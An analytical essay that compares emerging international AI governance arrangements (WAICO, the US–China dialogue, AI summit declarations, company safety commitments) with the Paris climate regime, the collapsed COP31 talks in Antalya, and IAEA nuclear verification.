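The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated, has almost the opposite membership. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones among them. None was a member of the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported that another eight countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. Georgia, also one of the eight, had signed the Council of Europe's convention too. By November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

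The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China was the first to ratify, the ministry said at a briefing on 9 November, as reported by Yicai. On 18 November Russia published its government's decision to accept the agreement, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The Russian business site Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

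Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. One of the organisation's four purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but its listed functions mostly involve spreading the technology and coordinating policy. They include matching supply and demand for AI among members, helping them build capacity, aligning their strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. None of these functions obliges a developer to test a model or hold back a dangerous one.

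WAICO could become stronger. It is open to every state, and its council can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting if it cannot reach consensus, which no COP can do on a disputed climate decision. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules that the UN could hardly ignore, but warns that an organisation that started work with three members and failed to attract many more would have a doubtful future. Even with more members, WAICO would not cover American developers unless the United States joined. China's foreign ministry also describes the immediate priority as practical cooperation with developing countries, which may be worthwhile but is a different aim from preventing a catastrophe at the frontier.

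### The US–China dialogue

The dialogue between the United States and China leaves out nearly every other government, but these two have legal power over most frontier developers. It is harder to tell which dangers the dialogue covers. The White House promised a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The promise was therefore too vague to determine whether the United States should have alerted China to a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

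In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the US-China AI dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (summarised in HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

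Xi and Trump met on 19 November. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

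The most specific result came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times. According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their published accounts. The 2026 understanding covers much more, but its wording is known only from one side. Its main terms also have no agreed definition, so "involved" could describe an officer who takes five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

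Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, the two governments may find it hard to write limits that would matter in a crisis.

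The three arrangements leave different gaps:

| | Council of Europe convention | WAICO | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Outside | Takes part |
| China | Outside | Ratified | Takes part |
| Private developers | Each member chooses how to address them | No direct duties | No published duties |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded | Spoken understanding on human involvement |
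| Legal status, 4 December 2026 | Not in force | Needs three ratifications; at least two governments have accepted it | No treaty |

### Scoring the rules by danger

In 2026 an analyst scored 21 prominent instruments, including laws, international declarations and company policies, on how well each covers 29 kinds of AI risk. An instrument got 0 for not mentioning a risk, 1 for mentioning it without doing anything about it, 2 for specific provisions or recommended practices, and 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties or an oversight body. The average of all 609 scores was 0.64 out of 3.

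The 29 risks fall into eight groups. When the analyst combined the scores by group, 58% of the 168 results were 0 and only 2%, or three or four results, were 3. Risks to do with AI alignment and control averaged highest, at 1.04, and economic risks lowest, at 0.30. Coordination in a crisis was among eleven kinds of risk that hardly any instrument addressed. The highest scores of all went to company policies, though each covers only its own company. Anthropic's scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act.

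The scores depend on one analyst's choice of instruments and reading of the texts, although the analyst published the reasoning for others to check. They measure what a document contains, not whether anyone follows it. WAICO and the US–China dialogue came too late to be included.

The average of 0.64 is also hard to interpret, because a low average can mean either that nobody covers a danger or that the instruments specialise. If 29 treaties each scored 3 on a different one of the 29 risks and 0 on the rest, every risk would be fully covered, yet the matrix would average only about 0.1. The average can also overstate coverage, since a policy that binds one laboratory can score as high as a provision that applies to every developer on earth. Specialisation distorts the averages for single risks less, and it does not explain the near-absence of 3s. If specialised bodies were filling the gaps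 with enforceable rules, the matrix should contain far more than three or four scores of 3.

### Whether a few participants would be enough for AI

Some people think AI needs a much smaller agreement than climate change does. Almost every economy burns fossil fuels, whereas frontier AI depends on a short supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. A handful of American and Chinese companies train the most capable models. In principle, an agreement among the United States, China and a few supplier countries could cover nearly all of this activity without the other 180 or so governments.

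The argument holds for today's frontier. American export controls already rely on the concentration of the chip supply, though the United States uses them against China and not to enforce a shared safety rule. The controls also illustrate how that concentration could erode. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended them to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without owning hardware. Bessent said in the television interview that The Straits Times reported that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China catches up, the present suppliers will lose most of their hold over half of the frontier.

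Cheaper training could further increase the number of states and companies able to build advanced models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, a model that costs $1 billion in computing to train today would cost about $5.5 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. Developers can also publish a model for anyone to download, and an agreement about chips would then do little to control its use.

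How much this matters depends on the danger. If loss of control is a risk mainly from the most capable systems, the dangerous developers will be those at the frontier, and there may never be many of them. But if a model of some fixed ability can help a novice make a biological weapon, the number of people with access to that ability will grow every year. An agreement among a few members could delay this second danger, perhaps for long enough to build defences, but containing it would take many more members. Gill, the UN envoy, therefore has reason to look beyond a few American and Chinese laboratories.

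A small agreement is easier to negotiate, but each member's departure does more damage. The Paris Agreement lost the United States and still covers most of the world's emissions. A US–China agreement on AI would end if either country left.

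## How commitments are made

The Paris Agreement could survive the departure of the United States partly because each member writes its own climate plan. No government had formally promised its plan in exchange for the American one, so the other plans still stood when the United States left. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, rested on a bargain in which governments negotiated each other's emissions targets.

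### From negotiated targets to national plans

At Kyoto in 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The EU accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Australia won the right to emit 8% more than in 1990. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, which was easy because its emissions had fallen by more than a third after the Soviet economy collapsed. Developing countries, including China, had no limits.

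Because each Kyoto target was legally binding, governments had good reason to hold out for an easy one or stay out of the treaty. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Canada ratified the protocol, then withdrew when its emissions were heading far above its target. The amendment setting targets for 2013 to 2020 entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

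The Paris Agreement replaced this bargaining with a cycle:

1. Every five years, each member submits its climate plan, or NDC.
2. It takes measures at home and reports on its progress.
3. All members take part in the global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries.
4. Each member then submits a new plan, which should take account of the stocktake and go further than the last one.

The hope is that governments will join more readily if they choose their own first step, and that publicity and growing trust will lead them to take larger steps. Even the procedural part of the cycle is running late, since most members missed the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 plans.

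Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires governments to prepare, submit and maintain successive plans and to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them. A government that submits nothing therefore breaks the treaty, but one that tries seriously and misses its target does not necessarily break it, because the treaty requires governments to try to meet their targets, not to succeed. Each government also decides the size of its own target.

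Governments chose the verbs in the Paris Agreement with care. The final draft in 2015 said that developed countries "shall" adopt emissions targets for their whole economies. The American delegation objected because a new legal duty would probably have needed the Senate's approval. The UN secretariat read out a change to "should", presenting it as the correction of a clerical error, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

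### What the International Court of Justice added

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found on 23 July 2025 that governments' freedom to set their own targets has limits. Many governments had assumed they could choose any target they liked. The General Assembly had requested the advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, after a campaign by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that a country's plan must reflect its highest possible ambition and go further than its previous plan. The plans together must also be capable of achieving the temperature goal. Governments must prepare and pursue their plans with due diligence, meaning the care a responsible government would take given its means and the seriousness of the danger.

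The court also found that customary international law, which grows out of the settled practice of states and binds them even if they have signed no treaty, requires every state to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. The United States therefore still has obligations after leaving the Paris Agreement. The court said a state may be acting unlawfully if it fails to protect the climate from emissions, for example by producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them or subsidizing them. A state in breach may have to stop and, if the causal link to the damage is direct and certain enough, pay compensation.

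An advisory opinion is not binding, though the duties it describes are. The larger limitation is that the court did not say how much any country, such as India or Canada, has to cut its emissions. A government can therefore keep claiming that its present plan is the most ambitious one possible until a court with jurisdiction disagrees.

The opinion also gave more weight to the texts that governments adopt at COPs. The Paris Agreement's goal is to hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The judges treated 1.5°C as the primary goal because later COP decisions, which all members had accepted, gave it priority. Most COP decisions create no legal duty by themselves, but they can affect how a court reads the treaty. Governments in Antalya therefore had legal as well as political reasons to dispute two words.

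### How the COP came to work by consensus

At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments could not agree on the voting rule, rule 42, in their draft rules of procedure. They have applied the draft without that rule ever since, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31* explains. They therefore decide by consensus, and a single country can in principle block any decision.

In practice, the president of the conference has some discretion. In Cancún in 2010, the conference's Mexican president declared an agreement adopted over Bolivia's objections, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. A president could hardly overrule the EU's 27 members that way, or Saudi Arabia backed by the Arab Group.

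Defenders of consensus point to what it has produced. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, cites the Paris Agreement, though he now wants outside advice on reform, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. The ICJ also could not have relied so heavily on COP decisions if a third of the members had voted against them.

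Pressure for a voting rule comes mainly from countries that expect to be in the majority. Panama went to Antalya asking for a way to make decisions by simple majority. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have long proposed amending the UN climate convention so that members could vote when talks deadlock. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), a blog that campaigns for voting, reports that the conference put the proposal "in abeyance" on the opening day, which kept it off the working agenda. The European Commission is preparing reform proposals but has not put forward an alternative to consensus.

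Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister who led the negotiations, complained that changing the consensus rule itself takes consensus. That is true of the rules of procedure, but Article 15 lets members amend the convention by a three-quarters vote as a last resort. Such an amendment enters into force only after three-quarters of the members have ratified it, and applies only to those members. Its supporters would also have to get it onto the agenda, which members adopt by consensus.

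Voting might achieve less than its supporters hope. A majority in Antalya could have adopted a sentence about fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia would still have written its own NDC. Voting would help most with decisions that a majority can carry out without the minority, such as how to spend a fund.

### The Antalya Pact

COP31 opened on 9 November 2026, with Türkiye holding the presidency and Australia running the negotiations. Besides the scheduled agenda, the two governments wanted a cover decision, a political text that states a COP's main message. Their Antalya Pact consisted of two such decisions, a two-page one for the members of the convention and a longer one for the members of the Paris Agreement.

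Most of the fight was about a sentence adopted at COP28 in Dubai in 2023, which called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The next paragraph of the Dubai text listed carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide at a power station or factory before it reaches the air) among the technologies that countries should speed up. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) compares that text with the final draft in Antalya. The draft's preamble recalled the whole Dubai outcome without naming fossil fuels. Its operative part, which told governments what to do, added a carbon capture target of at least a billion tonnes by 2035.

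The draft also proposed raising electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35% by 2035. How much replacing petrol cars and gas boilers with electric ones cuts emissions depends on how clean the electricity is. An earlier version had tied the target to tripling renewable energy, but according to Down To Earth, the final version dropped that link.

The text repeated an ambition to triple finance by 2035 for adaptation, meaning protection against the effects of warming, but did not specify the starting amount. Tripling the roughly $40 billion that rich countries had aimed to provide in 2025 would give $120 billion a year, the figure developing countries wanted, while tripling the roughly $26 billion that the UN Environment Programme counted for 2023 would give $78 billion.

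Only some governments refused the draft, though almost everyone disliked something in it. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, said the bloc would not endorse a text that "does not even mention fossil fuels". Panama's negotiator, Ana Aguilar, objected that the draft repeated old commitments, weakened some of them and relied too much on carbon capture, as Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize, Britain and Norway also objected.

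India, speaking for a group called the Like-Minded Developing Countries, complained instead that the draft diluted the responsibility of rich countries. The text acknowledged that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5°C, the total that the world can emit without going past that limit, but did not say whose emissions they were. The group was nevertheless ready to go ahead with the draft. Veja's *Fracasso da COP31 reacende pressão por reforma das negociações climáticas da ONU* notes that China did not formally oppose it either.

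The conference president, Murat Kurum, told delegates on 22 November that there was no consensus and that neither decision had passed. Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun (2026) report in *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* that he refused to offer another text and left the stage while delegates were still speaking. COP31 was the longest COP on record and the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without adopting its cover decision.

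### What the conference still adopted

The presidency counts 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Among other things, governments

- set the rules for a work programme on climate finance in 2027 and 2028;
- extended by three years a programme on the "just transition", which deals with workers and communities that depend on polluting industries;
- created a task force to improve 59 indicators of progress on adaptation;
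- moved the Adaptation Fund, which dates from the Kyoto era, fully under the Paris Agreement.

Most of these decisions set up further work. For example, negotiators extended the just-transition programme but could not agree on the functions or governance of the mechanism meant to follow it. Mail & Guardian expects them to take this up again in June 2027.

The failures were closer to the central problem. Governments adopted no decision on the programme for cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to it, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank quoted by Down To Earth (2026). Governments also failed to agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain. Under the draft rules of procedure, both items automatically go on the agenda for next year's meeting in Addis Ababa.

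Some governments made promises outside the negotiations, where they did not need Saudi or European consent. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that about 80 countries signed up to the 35% electrification target, even though the target had failed along with the pact. Groups of countries are also promoting "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels. Such coalitions can ask more of their members than a COP can, but they leave out the countries whose oil and coal matter most.

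### Accounts of who was to blame

The public record shows who refused the pact's final draft, but it is much less clear who made the draft unacceptable. In *What really happened at COP31?*, OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, argues that oil producers accepted the draft despite their reservations, while the governments that rejected it blamed others. He accuses the EU of hypocrisy because it has delayed its methane rules for oil and gas importers until 2029 and nearly doubled its imports of liquefied gas between 2021 and 2025. These are fair criticisms of European policy, but they don't show that the draft was adequate.

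Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also hold the EU responsible. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that follows the talks from developing countries' side, and rely partly on unnamed sources. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out and pressed a developing country to support its wording. They also dispute the claim that more than 130 countries backed a reference to the transition, listing negotiating groups with over 100 members that did not. The convention has only 198 parties, so at least 30 countries would have to be counted on both sides. Some may have disagreed with the groups that spoke for them, or one of the counts may be too high.

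Supporters of the EU's position see the refusal as a response to earlier vetoes. Bowen told Australia's public broadcaster that Saudi Arabia had insisted "these words must be out", according to Goodfellow. Reuters' *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026) reports that several negotiators from Europe, Africa, Latin America and small islands believed Saudi officials had unusually close access to the two presidencies. Saudi Arabia did not respond. Kurum denied favouring anyone and called the EU's focus on fossil fuels a key obstacle.

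Turkish presidency sources told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia eventually accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then raised objections over trade. This seems to contradict Bowen, but he and the sources may have been describing different moments or different wording. AFP's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) mentions a last-minute proposal with a "veiled reference" to a phase-out, which could be what the Saudis accepted and the Europeans found too weak.

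Who deserves the blame depends partly on whether the starting point is the Dubai decision, which every government had accepted three years earlier. If it is, the oil producers were asking the others to step back from an existing promise. If not, the EU rejected a compromise that most governments could accept. The first view seems stronger, since the EU wanted the conference to repeat words that Saudi Arabia had already agreed to. But the EU also gambled by rejecting the rest of the pact for the sake of those words, and it got neither the words nor the pact.

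### What governments and companies have promised on AI

The AI summits have rarely ended in a deadlock like Antalya's, mainly because governments can decline to sign without stopping the others. This makes a text easy to produce, so the fact that a summit produced one is little evidence that the text is strong.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify shared risks and build national policies in response. The declaration contains no specific requirements for developers, and its commitments are so broad that a government would find them hard to break.

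The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the most specific promise of the series, and it came from companies. Sixteen developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each promised to

- assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training, and before release;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
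- explain how it would keep the risk below those thresholds;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris.

The fourth promise would deal with much of the danger from frontier AI if every developer kept it and set strict thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, can raise any it finds inconvenient, and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It need only involve governments and other outsiders "as appropriate". The commitments therefore resemble the Paris Agreement's self-chosen targets, except that no treaty backs them and companies aren't expected to make each version stricter than the last.

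The Paris summit in February 2025 turned towards economic opportunity. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that said little about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. In New Delhi a year later, the United States signed again, but the declaration asked for even less on dangerous capabilities. Separately, several developers at the New Delhi summit promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

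Governments did not try to negotiate commitments at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Under the General Assembly's resolution, the two co-chairs summarize the discussion, and the summary does not need any government's agreement. After the second Dialogue, in 2027, the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Those could have more political weight than a summary, but they would not be rules.

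On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor would be an advance on the Seoul commitments, which made the role of outsiders largely optional. But the accord covers only American companies, and appointing an auditor does not commit a company to stop if the auditor finds a danger.

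| Text | Who made the promise | What they promised | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To identify shared risks and develop policies | No |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 developers at first | To set risk thresholds and hold back models that exceed them | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US and UK | To promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No |
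| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | To cooperate, including on shared safety tools | No |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nobody; the co-chairs summarise | Nothing | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | No |

### Whether keeping a promise shows that it mattered

States may comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Even if every signatory of these texts kept its word, then, that might prove little. Downs and his colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters less than clear rules and practical help. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far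 it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

A simple model shows why depth calls for enforcement. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and that each unit of emissions one of them cuts is worth b to every country, including itself. Cutting x units costs the country cx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Acting alone, a country cuts until the next unit costs as much as it gains from it, which happens at x = b/c. Counting the benefit to all ten, the best cut is ten times as large. If a treaty asks each country to cut x, a country that secretly goes back to b/c gains

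(c/2)(x − b/c)².

A treaty that requires b/c will have perfect compliance and change nothing, because members would do that much anyway. Requiring twice as much creates some temptation to cheat. Requiring the full ten times b/c creates 81 times as much temptation, because the effort beyond b/c is nine times as large and the temptation grows with its square. Members would then need a correspondingly larger penalty for cheating, or some other reason to comply.

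Even if every government submitted its NDC, that would be weak evidence that the Paris Agreement works, because a government can submit a plan it would have followed anyway. Compliance with the Bletchley Declaration would be even weaker evidence that the declaration works. A treaty that requires a 10% cut and gets 6% also achieves more than one that requires 1% and gets it, despite its worse compliance record.

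Defenders of shallow agreements reply that governments can strengthen them later. Their best example is the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required no cuts in the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Two and a half years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 its members agreed to end that use by 2000. The first agreement had given governments a place to meet, a shared body of evidence and a text to amend. But the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica had also alarmed governments, and industry had found substitutes at a tolerable cost.

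Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group can achieve deeper cooperation by starting with the most committed states and admitting others gradually than by letting every state in at the outset, because reluctant founders keep the terms weak. The climate COP, which has nearly 200 members and no voting rule, was open to all states from the start.

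The AI summits have been running for longer than governments took to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, but their commitments have not grown steadily stronger. The firmest promise about dangerous models came at the second of four summits, and the White House Accord addresses auditing but does not renew that promise. The Paris Agreement's commitments are more plausibly getting stronger, because its members have to keep submitting climate plans (NDCs) and the ICJ has narrowed what those plans may contain. But governments failed to adopt guidance on NDCs in Antalya, and that guidance was one of the few ways governments themselves could have asked for more in the plans.

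## How compliance is checked

The Paris Agreement lets governments choose their own targets, but most must report on their progress. Article 13 requires them to publish a biennial transparency report in a common format and let experts from other countries examine it. Only the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion. How well the experts can check a report depends on what they are allowed to see and on whether anyone can measure emissions without the government's help.

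### A climate report from inventory to questions

Each report starts from a national inventory of greenhouse gases. Few of the numbers in it come from instruments on chimneys. For most sources, officials multiply an activity by an emission factor, the average amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases:

emissions = activity × emission factor.

Burning a tonne of hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country whose power stations burn 10 million tonnes a year records about 24 million tonnes of emissions. For methane from dairy farming, officials multiply the number of cows by roughly 120 kg a year. If the multiplier is 20% too low, the reported emissions will also be 20% too low.

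The government also reports its progress towards its climate plan, and rich countries must report the finance they have provided. Reporting on adaptation is encouraged but not compulsory (Icmeli, 2026, *Transparency Outlook*).

A team of foreign experts then checks whether the government's report is complete and follows the rules. The team asks the government questions and publishes recommendations, but it is not allowed to judge whether the country's target is adequate. The Paris Agreement requires the process to be "non-intrusive" and "respectful of national sovereignty", so reviewers cannot visit a power station unannounced.

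Reviewers have even less freedom when a target is conditional. Many developing countries promise deeper emissions cuts if they receive enough money or technology. According to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), review teams should let the government say whether its conditions were met. If the government says they were not met, or only partly met, the team should normally not assess progress towards that target.

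In the last stage, other governments submit written questions and the country presents its report in an open session. Only three countries did this in June 2025 and nine that November. According to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026), 37 countries, including China, received 148 questions from 25 parties in June 2026, an average of four per country.

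The first reports were due by 31 December 2024. By a rough count, 120 of the agreement's 195 members at the time had to meet that deadline. Two months later, 105 members had submitted reports and 90 had not (Pingault and Martius, 2025, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*). By the end of October 2026, 137 members had submitted, covering about 85% of global emissions (WAM, 2026, *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches*). The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. On 5 November Kazakhstan became the third country to submit one, after Colombia and Türkiye.

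Many of the governments whose reports are late probably lack staff and expertise rather than having something to hide. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), developing countries describe small teams, high staff turnover and heavy reliance on foreign consultants. The reviews are also slow. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reports that more than 300 experts had completed 50 reviews by the end of 2025. The first reports track progress from 2020 to 2022, so the governments that met in June 2026 were questioning each other about events at least three years old.

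### What outsiders can measure in the air

A government can understate its emissions, but the gas still reaches the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. In November 2026 the World Meteorological Organization put carbon dioxide at 53% and methane at 167% above their preindustrial concentrations, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 reveals how climate risks outpace global action* (2026). These measurements are a reliable check on the world total, but tracing emissions to a single country is much harder, especially for carbon dioxide, because plants, soils and oceans exchange roughly twenty times as much carbon with the air each year as fossil fuels add. Statistics on fuel production and trade are often a better check on a country's carbon dioxide emissions.

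Methane inventories are less reliable, and outside measurement has exposed large errors in them, which can arise even when nobody lies. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (2018), by Ramón Alvarez and colleagues, combined measurements at oil and gas sites with readings from aircraft and estimated that the American industry had released 13 million tonnes in 2015, about 60% more than the government's inventory showed. The researchers attributed the gap to the inventory's use of average leaks from equipment in normal operation, which missed rare, very large leaks, such as a storage tank venting through an open hatch.

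Measurement can also reveal deliberate cheating. The Montreal Protocol required countries worldwide to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical with no natural source, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions had been rising since about 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half or more of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

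Satellites can now spot individual methane plumes, and the UN Environment Programme alerts the government or company responsible. In October 2025 the programme reported that the share of alerts receiving a reply had risen from 1% to 12%. The Paris Agreement does not require anyone to reply. Britain and Switzerland voluntarily compare their emissions inventories with atmospheric measurements.

### How nuclear inspectors work

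The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much stronger rights. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. The agency aims to notice in time if a state diverts enough for a bomb. For planning, it sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

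Safeguards begin with accounting. The operator of a plant keeps records, the state reports them, and inspectors check the balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer should be zero, but no measurement is exact. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, which the agency counts as enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

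They don't have to open every container. Suppose a state must take material from r containers to collect enough for a bomb, and inspectors check a random share s of all the containers. The chance that they check at least one of those r containers is about

1 − (1 − s)ʳ.

If a state needs to take nuclear material from 20 containers and inspectors check a random tenth of all containers, they have an 88% chance of checking at least one of those 20. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which a laboratory can test for microscopic particles of enriched uranium or plutonium.

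Sampling by the International Atomic Energy Agency has caught states that lied. North Korea said in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but the agency's samples showed that it had done so several times. In 2003 inspectors found enriched uranium particles at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there.

The agency's worst failure was in Iraq. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre and confirmed that the declared material was in place. Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors missed it because they checked only what Iraq had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take samples at undeclared ones. More than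 140 states have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

The need for states' consent also limits the agency in other ways. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2025 it reported that it had been unable to verify this stock for five months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the agency cannot disable a nuclear facility remotely.

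The treaty also exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from compulsory safeguards. They include the United States and China, which have most of the frontier AI developers. An IAEA for AI would therefore have to inspect two governments that have never had to accept IAEA inspection. The United States did accept Soviet and later Russian inspectors under bilateral arms treaties, which suggests that rivals can inspect each other when both want to. But China has never let another state inspect its nuclear arsenal.

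### Who may examine a frontier model

The developer of a frontier model holds its weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves), training records and internal test results, and usually decides what outsiders see. Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, not under a statute. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed its first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

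These bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but membership gives an institute no right to examine a closed model. Their first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they needed no special access.

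The main legal exception is in the EU, where the European Commission has the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to accept embedded outside evaluators, but the arrangement is voluntary and either company can withdraw.

Regulators of other products have stronger powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they sell a device, and the FDA can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates this arrangement "strong" on accountability. But most of these devices do one narrow task, such as reading a scan, and reviewers can still judge whether they do it well.

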